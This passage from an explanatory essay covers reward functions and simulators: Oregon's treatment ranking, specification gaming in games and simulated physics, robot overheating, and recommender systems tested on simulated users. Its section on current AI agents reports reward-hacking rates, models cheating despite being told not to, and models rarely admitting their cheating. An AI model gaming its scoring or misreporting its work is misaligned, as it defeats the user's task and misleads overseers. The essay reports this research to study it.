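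Some of the moves followed an explicit rule. For example, if treating a severe illness ranked above preventing it, the members reversed the order. But the commission left most of the data unchanged. The figures for improvement in quality of life still depended on the doctors' estimates and on a survey in which coma scored as milder than acne. Someone was likely to notice a familiar treatment in the wrong place, but an error about a rare disease could easily go unnoticed. The commission suggested that a panel of experts might check the outcome data.

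There is a good case for repairing a list by hand, because a doctor's objection to a ranking is an independent check, and she may be right before she can state a general principle. The comparison by Tengs and colleagues gives this some support, since the 1991 list matched published cost-effectiveness estimates better than the 1990 list had, though it made so little use of cost. The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb* also approves of the subjective element in Oregon's decisions. But once the members have moved items until the list agrees with their judgement, that agreement is no evidence for the formula. The list is also less useful for finding errors in their judgement, which was Eddy's reason for having a formula.

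Correcting a premise can create a new problem. The George H. W. Bush administration rejected Oregon's plan because it thought the quality-of-life scores conflicted with the law against disability discrimination. The commission removed the scores and made more changes by hand, and the Clinton administration approved the plan in 1993. According to Baker, Kaplan was angry because the new method gave too little credit to treatments that improve a disabled person's life without saving it or curing the disability.

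The Oregon Health Services Commission began work on another method in December 2005, according to its *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* (2006). The resulting formula, described in the State of Oregon's *Prioritization Methodology*, multiplies a weight for each category by scores for a treatment's effects, its effectiveness and the need for it. Cost is used only to break ties. The commission adjusted fewer than 5% of the items by hand, compared with over 70% under the previous method, so its members had evidently turned most of their judgements into a general rule. The small number of adjustments does not show that those judgements were right, because the members used the same sense of what was important to decide which items to adjust.

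## Loopholes found by agents in simulated games and physics

Oregon's formula could only rank treatments that the commission had already listed. A learning program can try millions of ways to raise a score, including many its designers never thought of, so it is much more likely to expose the score's flaws. Researchers who train such programs in games and simulated physics have collected many examples of behaviour that scores well but defeats the designers' purpose.

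### How an agent learns from a score

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The designers write a reward, which is a rule that turns events into a number. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The simulator gives the agent a description of its situation, such as the picture on a game's screen.
2. The agent picks an action, and the simulator computes what happens next.
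3. The reward rule assigns a number to the result.
4. After many actions, the training program adjusts the agent so that behaviour with a high total reward becomes more likely.

The reward is the objective here, and in the simplest set-up it is the agent's only information about what the designers want. If a loophole earns more reward than the intended behaviour, training makes the agent more likely to use it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that the learning algorithm is working well when this happens, and that a better algorithm may find loopholes a weaker one would miss.

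Some risk of this kind is almost unavoidable. A reward is "unhackable" if raising it never lowers what the designers want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that if the agent may follow any policy, including random mixtures of actions, and two rewards rank behaviour differently, one can be unhackable with respect to the other only if one of them is constant. Each reward adds up points for how often the agent does each thing. If two rewards weight those things differently, the agent can usually do a little more of one and a little less of another so that one total rises and the other falls. The proof shows that such behaviour exists, but a particular agent may never find it.

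### The boat that never finished

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that they should finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how OpenAI trained an agent on these points, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race.

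The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never needed to finish. It still scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

Whether circling scores higher than racing depends on how long the run lasts. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the course has 40 targets and takes 60 seconds, and a lap of the lagoon takes six seconds and hits three targets. After 60 seconds, the racing boat has hit 40 targets and the circling boat has hit 30. The race is then over, but the circling boat can continue, and after 120 seconds it has hit 60. If the designers had stopped every run after a minute, racing would have scored higher and they might never have noticed the flaw.

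A bonus for finishing would make racing the better strategy only if it were large enough for the length of the run. In a two-minute run, a 10-point bonus would leave the racer with 50 points against the circling boat's 60. A 30-point bonus would put the racer ahead with 70, but in a three-minute run the circling boat would score 90 and win again. OpenAI suggested having agents learn from human demonstrations or from people's feedback on their behaviour, and thought that very little feedback might have kept the boat from circling.

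### A reward that leaves something out

Researchers in digital evolution had met the same problem decades earlier. They generate many candidate designs, score each one with a "fitness function", copy the best with random changes, and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from this field.

In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures, built from blocks, that could move across land. Their fitness was their average speed during a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. A rigid tower that topples moves its centre sideways by about half its height, so a taller body gets a higher average speed without taking a step. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

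Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that stood still. To close this loophole, he instead measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures then evolved into a long pole with a heavy head. They toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air, and scored nearly ten times as well as before without jumping.

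### A simulator with the wrong physics

The falling creatures broke no laws of physics, and a real tower built the same way would also fall. But some of Sims's swimming creatures swam at physically impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly, which worked because the simulator miscalculated fast motion.

It used the Euler method, the same kind of step-by-step calculation as in Beisbart's pendulum. A weight on a frictionless spring is a simpler system that shows the error. Its energy should stay constant, but with time steps of length *h* and a spring that oscillates at angular frequency ω, each step of the Euler method gives

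new energy = old energy × (1 + *h*²ω²)

If *h*ω = 0.01, the energy grows by 0.1% in ten steps, which hardly matters. If the spring vibrates 30 times as fast, the energy grows by 9% in every step and more than doubles in ten. Any simulated creature that can turn this extra energy into forward motion can therefore propel itself by twitching.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums that slow the cable. The score favoured low stress on the aircraft, the equipment and the pilot. Almost at once, the program produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. Some of them created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no force.

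We can tell the two faults apart by asking whether the behaviour would still work outside the simulator. If it would, as with the towers, the designers have to change the reward. If it wouldn't, as with Feldt's software, which would wreck a real aircraft, they have to repair the simulator. Lehman and colleagues call this second kind of discovery "unintended debugging".

Both physics errors were failures of verification, so the designers could find them without comparing the simulation with a real pool or aircraft carrier. Verification would not have caught a wrong value for the ground's friction.

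Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs matter even for agents in the real world, because the underlying problem is a false assumption, and designers make those about the real world too. For example, they might reward a program for smooth traffic and assume that the road system's software has no security holes.

### Why the designers noticed

The score alone revealed none of the reward flaws. Krcah's tenfold improvement looked like a success until he watched the creatures. OpenAI's staff could see a burning boat going in circles, and they knew that a racing boat should be trying to finish. This knowledge gave them a check independent of the reward, because nobody had thought to include something so obvious in it.

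Feldt became suspicious before he knew what was wrong, because he had expected a hard problem to take many generations to solve. In other cases, it took an expert to notice the flaw. Marc Schoenauer used digital evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, and was delighted by the very high scores. Then a specialist looked at the resulting layouts and said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them.

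Watching an agent can also fail to reveal a flaw. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on the judgments of people who watched it try to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the judges.

These stories are good evidence that simulation can expose a flaw in a reward, but not of how often it does. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprises, so the collection leaves out flaws that researchers never noticed.

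### Heat that the simulator left out

By contrast, a simulated walk can look right and still fail on a real robot because of something the simulator doesn't model. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, trained a controller for a four-legged robot in a simulator that didn't include motor temperatures. It could climb stairs and slopes, but when the real robot carried 5 kg at one metre per second, a motor overheated and the robot shut down after 19 minutes.

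Watching more simulated walks would not have revealed that the motors heat up, because the simulator did not track temperature. Even if it had, a normal training run would have shown little warming, because runs lasted only seconds and motors take tens of minutes to warm up. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 watts of heating raises a motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by about 20 degrees in the long run.

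To fix this, they recorded a real robot for more than eight hours and fitted a model of how its motors heat and cool. For the original controller's simulated gait with a 5 kg load, the model predicted that the hottest motor would eventually reach about 131°C, far above the shutdown point of about 86°C. They then added a penalty for predicted heat to the reward. The new controller walked for 174 minutes in a slightly warmer room, until the battery ran out. In simulation, both controllers had stayed upright in nearly all trials on difficult terrain, so checking only for falls would have given a designer no reason to prefer the new one.

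Other teams had the same trouble. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) report that a different robot carrying a 3 kg load stopped after about seven minutes, but walked for more than 26 minutes once the reward included temperature. They tested outdoors and could not start both runs at the same motor temperature, so the size of the improvement is less certain. In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) built a walking version of Disney's snowman. Its small neck motors often overheated under the heavy head in early experiments, so they fitted a temperature model to 20 minutes of motor recordings. Without a heat penalty, one motor reached 100°C within 40 seconds. Harsh footsteps also spoiled the character, so they added a penalty for sudden changes in the feet's vertical speed, which cut the average sound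 level by 13.5 decibels.

An engineer might have foreseen the overheating from the torques the simulators already computed, because a motor's heating grows with the square of its torque, but she would have needed knowledge about motors that the original simulator did not contain. These teams also had an advantage that many designers lack, because a robot that overheats stops walking. When designers reward a recommender system for watch time, the missing variable may be how well a person's life is going, and a decline in that causes no comparable breakdown in the system.

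### How often current AI agents exploit their scoring

The boat is an early example from this research. Many of today's agents are language models that write programs, handle files and carry out long tasks on a computer. Researchers now measure how often these agents engage in reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests that it pays for itself. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates of reward hacking:

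| Model | Rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The tests covered 25 scenarios. Even the lowest rate can matter because agents meet such opportunities many times a day, as Gray Swan notes in comments quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At 0.8%, an agent would exploit about eight of every thousand opportunities like those in the tests.

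In May, Thaman (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that 13 older models had reward hacking rates between 0% and 13.9%. The higher figures in December don't show that the problem grew, because the two projects used different tasks and models. Thaman also found that models with rates near zero on standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions, so a low score on an easy test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on harder tasks.

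It is unclear whether more capable models exploit loopholes more often. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports no clear trend in its cybersecurity tests, though every model tried to cheat in some runs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews several studies and finds conflicting results.

Unlike the boat's agent, which had no concept of a race, a language model may well be able to describe what its user wants. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models showed awareness that their exploits went against users' intentions, and disavowed such strategies when asked. In one set of METR results that Rogero reproduces, the cheating rate was 80% both before and after researchers added "Please do not cheat". AISI's results are less uniform. The models it tested described their own cheating attempts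 as wrong less than half the time, so asking a model is an unreliable way to find out whether it cheated.

All these rates depend on someone recognising an exploit. Thaman's program flagged suspicious runs by fixed rules. He checked 50 of the unflagged runs by hand and found no exploits, but nearly 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain them, which matters for models whose rates are close to zero. AISI combines an automated monitor with manual review and treats its figures as lower bounds.

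Designers can remove many loopholes once they know about them. Thaman cut the rate of exploits by 88% by making the test environments harder to exploit, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to search benchmarks for scoring flaws. This search works best where people can state what counts as doing the task, as they usually can for a sorting program or a boat race.

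## Simulated users in tests of recommender systems

A recommender system is a program that chooses which videos, articles, adverts or products to show each person. Its objective is usually some form of engagement, meaning recorded use of a service, such as clicks or watch time. Designers may hope that engagement tracks welfare, which is how well a person's life goes for that person, but it is hard to tell whether an evening of watching videos did someone any good. When designers test a recommender on simulated users, they have to specify how those users behave, and they can easily build in the assumption that engagement tracks welfare.

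### Why designers simulate their users

A company's records show what people clicked on when it recommended certain videos, but not what they would have done if it had recommended others. *RecSim* (2019), Google Research's announcement of a platform for building simulated users, adds that many factors behind people's choices are never recorded. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that describes the platform, points out that most records come from systems that maximise immediate engagement. Such systems rarely try the sequences of recommendations that a system with a longer view would need to learn about.

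Live experiments can fill some of these gaps, but slowly. Ie and colleagues cite evidence that the number and quality of adverts change how people respond to them over months, and that more varied recommendations on YouTube had similarly slow effects. If the new idea is bad, real people have to put up with it throughout. Their behaviour is also hard to interpret, since someone may turn off a song because she dislikes it or because the doorbell rang.

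A program can reset a simulated viewer to the same moment and test how she reacts to each of two videos. No live experiment can make this comparison, because once a real viewer has watched one video, nobody can find out how she would have reacted to a different one at that moment.

RecSim runs one simulated user at a time, in five steps:

1. The simulator generates a set of available items.
2. The recommender sees some features of the items and of the user, and picks a few items to show.
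3. The user chooses one of them.
4. The user responds, for example by watching for a certain time.
5. The user's state changes, and the recommender learns how the user responded.

The user model determines how simulated users choose, respond and change, so it covers the last three steps. Designers can make it as simple or complicated as they like, and they can hide parts of the user's state from the recommender.

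### Chocolate and kale

*Developing an Environment* (2019), a tutorial for the RecSim platform, builds a user model in which each item has a "kaleness" *k* between 0 and 1. An item with *k* = 0 is chocolate, which is very engaging but makes users dissatisfied if they consume too much of it. An item with *k* = 1 is kale, which is less engaging but makes users more satisfied over time.

The user's state is a running total of past exposure, *n*, which rises with kale and falls with chocolate. After each item it becomes

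*n*′ = *b n* + 2(*k* − ½)

where *b* sets how much of the past carries over. Satisfaction, *s*, turns this total into a number between 0 and 1:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t n*))

where *t* sets how sensitive the user is. Watch time varies randomly, and its logarithm has the mean

*s* × (4*k* + 5(1 − *k*))

The tutorial lets designers choose the numbers. The values 4 and 5, *b* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.2 are for illustration. The tutorial adds random variation to exposure, which the figures below leave out.

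A new user starts at *n* = 0, with a satisfaction of 0.5. For chocolate, the mean of the logarithm is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the median watch time is e^2.5, or 12.2 seconds. For kale it is e^2, or 7.4 seconds. The chocolate lowers *n* to −1 and satisfaction to 0.45, so the next chocolate holds the user for only 9.5 seconds. If the recommender always shows the same kind of item, the median watch times are:

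| View | Only chocolate | Only kale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Long run | 1.8 | 33.9 |

Kale gets more watch time than chocolate from the third view on, and by the fourth it also has more in total. But at any level of satisfaction, 5*s* is more than 4*s*, so the next chocolate would always be watched longer than the next kale. Even a very dissatisfied user watches chocolate for 1.8 seconds and kale for 1.6. A recommender that considers only the next view therefore always shows chocolate, and ends up with about a twentieth of the watch time it could have had.

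Letting users choose doesn't solve the problem. In the tutorial, a user picks an item with probability proportional to e^(1−*k*), so someone who sees one chocolate and one kale takes the chocolate 73% of the time. Exposure then drifts down to about −4.6, and satisfaction falls to about 0.28.

A recommender designed to plan ahead may still fail to learn the long-term benefit of recommending kale, because one item changes satisfaction only slightly and random variation in watch time can hide the effect. Ie and colleagues describe a 2019 study that used RecSim to test two remedies. One makes the recommender repeat the same kind of item for several views, so that the effects add up, and the other applies a small penalty when it switches. With repetition, the recommender learned to perform almost as well as it would have with direct data on satisfaction.

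Few people could tell from the three equations when kale overtakes chocolate, or which learning method would detect this. The short-sighted recommender ends up with less engagement, so it fails by its own objective, as free choice does on Pancs and Vriend's ring of households.

The same equations imply that even a far-sighted recommender can increase engagement by making users less satisfied. Sessions in the tutorial have a fixed length, so choices near the end affect few later views. A user who has been shown only kale would watch a first chocolate item for 82 seconds, a second for 64 and a third for 48. Switching to chocolate for the last three views raises the total watch time for those views from about 102 seconds to 194, but lowers satisfaction from 0.88 to 0.71. Designers who measure only engagement within the session would count this as an improvement.

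### Users who watch more when they feel worse

In the tutorial's user model, satisfied people watch more. This assumption may be false for some people. Someone who uses a service compulsively might watch more as she becomes less satisfied. To simulate her, we can replace *s* with 1 − *s* in the watch-time formula and keep everything else the same.

| | Only chocolate | Only kale |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run satisfaction | 0.12 | 0.88 |
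| Watch time if satisfied users watch more | 1.8 | 33.9 |
| Watch time if dissatisfied users watch more | 81.8 | 1.6 |

The first view is the same in both versions because a new user's satisfaction starts at 0.5. After that, the versions move in opposite directions. In the second, chocolate scores highest on every view, so a recommender that plans ahead makes the same choices as a short-sighted one. Planning ahead, which fixed the problem in the first version, therefore doesn't help the user here.

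If the designers print out satisfaction as well as watch time, they will see that in the second version engagement is high but users are miserable. They can then reject engagement as an objective for people who resemble these simulated users, though they can't learn from any run whether real people do.

Sensitivity analysis can at least show how much the result depends on the answer. Suppose the formula gives a weight *w* to satisfaction and 1 − *w* to dissatisfaction. An all-kale diet then earns more watch time in the long run than an all-chocolate one only if *w* is above about 0.57. As with the relative value of long and short visits at the clinic, the designers have to look outside the simulator for the value of *w*.

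The designers might look in the company's records. A good test of the behavioural premise would be a long experiment that could show whether people who get a lot of chocolate watch less and less, as in the first version, or more and more, as in the second. But if watch time rose, the designers might conclude either that chocolate makes people compulsive or that people enjoy it and satisfied users watch more after all.

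Watch times cannot show which explanation is right, however many the company collects, because both explanations predict exactly the same ones. In the formula for satisfaction, 1 − *s*(*n*) = *s*(−*n*), so a world where chocolate makes people dissatisfied and dissatisfied people watch more produces the same watch times as a world where chocolate makes people satisfied and satisfied people watch more. The company would need other evidence. For example, it could ask people how they feel about the time they spent, as researchers have done with real users.

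The simulator also relies on its designers' value judgments, because it defines satisfaction as accumulated kale alone and they decided which items count as kale. If they label a silly comedy as chocolate, watching it lowers satisfaction by definition, even if real viewers would call it the best part of their day.

### What RecSim's developers expected of it

Ie and colleagues, who built the simulation platform RecSim, write that "we do not expect policies learned in simulation to be deployed in live systems". They want simulations that mirror specific aspects of user behaviour, so that researchers can compare algorithms under controlled conditions and find out where standard assumptions fail. They recommend the user models that come with RecSim as benchmarks only to people who study the particular effects those models illustrate.

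These disclaimers fit the chocolate example well. The example shows that short-sighted recommenders *can* defeat their own purpose, as long as some users might plausibly resemble the simulated ones. It could show that maximising long-term engagement is good for users only if the watch-time formula held for real people.

Another user model in the same paper has a similar premise. Each simulated user has a limited amount of time, and each video uses up its own length minus a bonus that grows with how much the user likes it. Suppose a user has 60 minutes and each video lasts four minutes. With no bonus, she watches 15 videos. With a one-minute bonus per video, she watches 20, for a total of 80 minutes. Better videos lead to more watching because the designers wrote the model that way.

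Ie and colleagues used this model to study recommenders that show several items at once. They found that planning ahead could still beat short-sighted methods when users chose items by a different rule from the one the algorithm assumed. This is a useful check on the choice rule, but it does not test the separate assumption that liking a video gives a user more time for the next one.

Another of their tests shows how much a technical conclusion can depend on the user model. They compared an algorithm that tries out different topics to learn a person's interests with one that caters to the average user. When users cared more about topic than about quality, the exploring algorithm got clicks 25.2% of the time and the other 17.6%. When topic mattered less, the figures were 9.8% and 9.6%. To judge whether exploring is worthwhile, a designer has to find out how much her users care about topic.

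Unrealistic simulated users are enough to answer some questions. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a food recommender whose users eat a lot of dessert. The recommender might be encouraging them, or it might just reflect what they already like. Yao and colleagues distinguish these explanations by simulating users with no tastes of their own, such as a "lazy" user who always accepts the top suggestion. If that user's diet shifts towards dessert, the recommender must be responsible. They also simulate users with strong preferences or aversions to see how the recommender responds to unusual people.

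This approach avoids much of the difficulty because it tests the recommender, which the designers can run directly. Yao and colleagues say that modelling people realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and they don't attempt it. Their test could show that a system would offer dessert every night to someone prone to skipping meals for it, even if such people are rare, but it would not show how many of them there are. The judgement that this would be bad for them also comes from outside the simulation, though hardly anyone would dispute it.

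### Four simulations of the filter bubble

Researchers have also used simulated users to study filter bubbles, in which recommendations show people an ever narrower range of content that matches their existing tastes. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compares four such studies that reached different conclusions.

Two of the papers, by Chaney and colleagues and by Mansoury and colleagues, attribute the problem to the recommender, which learns from behaviour that its own earlier suggestions influenced. This feedback makes people's behaviour too similar or promotes popular items at the expense of a minority's interests. The other two papers attribute the problem to the users. Jiang and colleagues found that a recommender can change how fast people's interests narrow, and Aridor and colleagues found that it can prevent narrowing that would otherwise happen.

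The user models differ in ways that might explain this. In Jiang's simulation, people like an item more each time they interact with it. In Aridor's, people vary in how much they dislike risk, and consuming one item changes what they expect from others. Chaney's and Mansoury's simulations include no such tendencies. But Winecoff and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether these differences are the reason, because the four teams also measured different things. Jiang and Aridor mostly looked at how one person's consumption changes over time. Chaney compared pairs of people with each other. Mansoury compared people's current preferences with their earlier ones, and men with women.

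Whether a recommender appears to create a filter bubble can depend on the measure. Suppose one person watches only jazz videos and another watches only chess videos. A recommender introduces each to the other's hobby, and soon both split their time equally between the two. Each person's interests are now broader, so by one measure the filter bubble is gone. But the two people's interests are also identical, so by the other measure the recommender has made everyone the same. Aridor's team calculated a measure similar to Chaney's, and by that measure their recommender also made users more alike. Part of the apparent disagreement was therefore about what to call a filter bubble.

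Winecoff and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to reproduce Chaney's results. Chaney's team paired each user with the user who had the most similar preferences and measured the overlap in the items they had consumed. They then compared each algorithm with an ideal recommender that has access to everyone's true preferences. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true preferences, whereas Chaney's team had used the algorithm's own estimates, which change whenever it retrains.

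The difference was one line among hundreds, but it reversed the conclusion. With Chaney's pairs, every algorithm made people more alike than the ideal recommender did, whereas two standard algorithms made them less alike when the other pairs were used.

The same recommendations to the same users can seem to have opposite effects, depending on how we pair users for comparison. Suppose Ann and Bob love jazz, and Cat and Dan love chess. A poor algorithm misclassifies Bob as a chess fan and Cat as a jazz fan, so it shows jazz videos to Ann and Cat and chess videos to Bob and Dan. If we pair people by their true tastes, Ann and Bob have watched none of the same videos, so the algorithm seems to drive similar people apart. If we pair them by the tastes the algorithm assigned them, Ann and Cat have watched exactly the same videos, so it seems to make people uniform.

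Neither version had a bug, and Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable, so verification would not have shown which one to use. A designer worried about uniformity first has to decide what is bad about it. If the worry is that people get recommendations meant for someone else, both results above describe the same failure. If the worry is that a whole society ends up watching the same few things, a measure based on pairs of similar users may not be the right one.

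Winecoff and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on a few standard measures and publish their code. Winecoff's team spent months reproducing the core findings of two simulations, even though both original reports were very detailed. Shared measures would make results easier to compare, but they wouldn't show which user model is closest to real people. To learn that, researchers have to fit the model to observations or test it against them. Winecoff and colleagues mention a physical model of San Francisco Bay that army engineers built in the 1950s and tuned to measurements of the actual bay. It indicated that a proposed dam would do great ecological harm without improving the water supply.

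### From a click to a satisfaction score

Companies have large amounts of data for tuning their simulated users. Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021) presented *RecSim NG*, a successor to RecSim that can estimate a user model's settings from records of behaviour. They still saw simulation mainly as a way to explore and compare methods, but added that it might also produce training data for live recommenders. Many newer simulators use language models, which can take a person's history as text and predict a reaction.

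*Beyond Action Imitation* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes DASH, a system that researchers at the Chinese internet company Tencent and the National University of Singapore built to simulate people who see adverts. DASH reads a user's profile, the past month of responses to adverts, and activity in apps, games, videos, articles and searches. It then writes the user's supposed thoughts about a new advert and predicts whether the user will skip it, click on it, buy something or complain. It predicted the recorded action in 63.5% of test cases.

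The prompt also asks for a satisfaction score from 1 to 4, and tells the language model how the score should relate to the action:

| Predicted action | Usual satisfaction score | Scores that need an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Click or purchase | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Skip | 1, 2 or 3 | 4 |
| Complaint | 1 | 2, 3 or 4 |

Acceptable reasons for giving a click a low score include an accidental tap, a reward for clicking, deception or an interruption. Chen and colleagues call the score an auxiliary part of the output. They don't evaluate it or use it as a training objective, and they say its use within the company is outside the paper's scope. It would therefore be unfair to treat the score as their considered theory of human welfare, but it is a clear example of how an instruction can build a premise about satisfaction into a simulator.

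Suppose a company used such scores to compare two adverts. Out of 100 simulated users, 35 click on the first and 60 on the second, and the rest skip. If clicks score 3 and skips score 2, average satisfaction is 2.35 for the first advert and 2.60 for the second. The company might report that the second advert got more clicks and also left people more satisfied. But because the satisfaction scores came from the clicks, the second finding would only repeat the first.

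The exceptions help only if the simulator can detect them. DASH's listed inputs include the advert's wording, pictures, price and promotion, but not what happens after the click. It may detect a misleading headline, but it has no direct information about whether the product broke within a week or the buyer regretted the purchase.

The written thoughts don't provide an independent check either. The researchers had a larger language model write examples for DASH to learn from. When the larger model predicted the wrong action, they told it what the user had actually done and asked for thoughts that would lead to that action. They then filtered out poor examples and rewarded DASH for thoughts that were coherent and consistent with both the user's history and the predicted action. This may well improve DASH's predictions, but no user confirmed having had those thoughts.

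DASH has one advantage over a simulator that models only clicks. Users can mark an advert as unwanted, and such complaints made up about 15% of a sample of the data. A complaint is a real person's judgement, so designers can use a simulator that predicts complaints well to find adverts that people dislike enough to report. It is much less useful for finding adverts that people click on willingly and regret later.

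Chen and colleagues hope to use the simulator to screen new strategies before live tests and to find adverts that are ineffective or harmful. They acknowledge that someone could use a realistic simulator to develop overly aggressive targeting, and say they restrict DASH to evaluation, diagnosis and producing extra data.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a simulator to provide the reward for training a recommender. The simulator is a language model that the team, which includes researchers at ByteDance, trained on records from a short-video platform to predict likes, shares, favourites, dislikes and comments. The recommender then learns by trial and error, like the agent in the boat race. It proposes several items for the same user history, the simulator predicts how the user would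 respond to each, and a formula adds up the parts of each predicted response, using chosen weights, to give the reward.

Li and colleagues describe these rewards as comparable estimates of what the user prefers, and note that a company can change the weights to suit different business objectives. The value premise therefore enters through the weights. Suppose a user would like one video, and would dislike another but comment on it angrily. If a like counts for 1, a dislike for −1 and a comment for 0, the first video scores 1 and the second −1. If a like counts for 1, a comment for 2 and a dislike for 0, the first video still scores 1 but the second scores 2. The simulator's predictions are the same under both sets of weights, and they could be perfectly accurate.

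In their own experiments, Li and colleagues used a simpler reward, the rating from one to five that the simulator predicts the user will give. A rating is closer to a judgement of quality than a click is, so it is a better reward for anyone who cares about welfare. A recommender trained this way matched or beat much larger language models at picking the item a user preferred. This is good evidence that the simulated ratings contain information about people's choices, but it doesn't show whether people were better off for choosing those items.

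### Giving habit and welfare their own terms

Other researchers build user models in which people can keep doing something that is bad for them. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, give each simulated user two ways of valuing an action. One is habit, which reflects how rewarding the action has been in the past. The other is planning, which works out where the action will lead. The user acts on a mixture of the two:

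value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

In an invented example, scrolling has a habitual value of 10 and a planned value of 3, while going for a run has a habitual value of 2 and a planned value of 8. With β = 0.5, scrolling scores 6.5 and running scores 5, so the user scrolls. With β = 0.8, scrolling scores 4.4 and running scores 6.8, so she runs. The scores are equal at a β of about 0.62. Below that, she scrolls even though running has the higher planned value, so her behaviour is not a reliable guide to what she would choose on reflection.

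The simulated world includes healthy activities, short and long sessions on social media, and unpleasant after-effects of excessive use. A short session has a 50% chance of turning into a long one. When the recommender's only objective was to maximise engagement, users who found most content addictive usually became what Livella and colleagues call "addicted", meaning they chose short-term rewards too often. Users who found most content non-addictive gradually left the platform for healthier activities.

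Livella and colleagues then added a second module to the recommender, which is rewarded when users avoid content and penalised when they stay too long. Addiction fell, but over time many users left altogether, which a company would be unlikely to accept. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users settled into a balance between social media and healthy activities. This version led to less addictive behaviour than the recommender that only maximised engagement, without losing engagement.

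High engagement and harm can occur together in this simulator, so it can expose a flaw that the original chocolate and kale model hides. But the harm occurs because the designers included after-effects and chose their severity. Livella and colleagues list the synthetic data and simplified users among the study's limitations, and say that their categories are not clinical diagnoses. The result is good evidence that a second module *could* help people who resemble the simulated users, but very weak evidence about how many such people there are or whether the same module would help them outside the simulation.

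*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulates people who get suggestions about where to go. It defines a person's welfare from an outing as what they get from the activity, minus the time and money spent on travel, plus a random term for everything else. Ordinary recommenders mostly estimate the value of the activity itself, so they may send someone across town for a slightly better meal.

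Uğurel and Yabe propose two rules for when a recommender should suggest an outing. The first requires that the person be sufficiently likely to gain from it overall. The second requires that the person's expected regret be small, where regret is how much better the best available option is than the suggested one. If no outing qualifies, the recommender makes no suggestion.

The two rules can give different results. Suppose a restaurant offers a person a benefit of 10 and costs 8 to reach, while a nearby café offers 6 and costs 1. The restaurant leaves her better off by 2, so it may pass the first rule. But the café would have left her better off by 5, so her regret is 3, and the restaurant would fail a strict version of the second rule. If traffic raises the cost of the trip to 12, the restaurant leaves her worse off by 2 and probably fails the first rule too. A recommender that ranks places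 only by benefit would suggest the restaurant with or without the traffic.

A simulator makes it easy to test such rules because it can compute what would have happened without the suggestion, which nobody can observe in real life. It also measures acceptance and benefit separately, so a suggestion that everyone follows can still count as a failure. Designers who want to know whether their objective conflicts with welfare have good reason to prefer this kind of simulator, because one that infers welfare from clicks could hardly show such a conflict.

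The designers still have to defend the way the simulator calculates welfare. Uğurel and Yabe assume that people travel only to reach their destination. This is probably close to the truth for a commuter stuck in traffic. But the simulator would also count a drive along the coast as a loss for someone who enjoys it, and the designers would have to ask her to find that out.

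## What studies of real users show about engagement and welfare

To find out whether engagement tracks welfare, researchers have to measure welfare independently of clicks. They have asked people which posts they wanted to see, paid others to quit a service and then asked how they felt, and changed the ranking of real feeds for months at a time.

### One user with two selves

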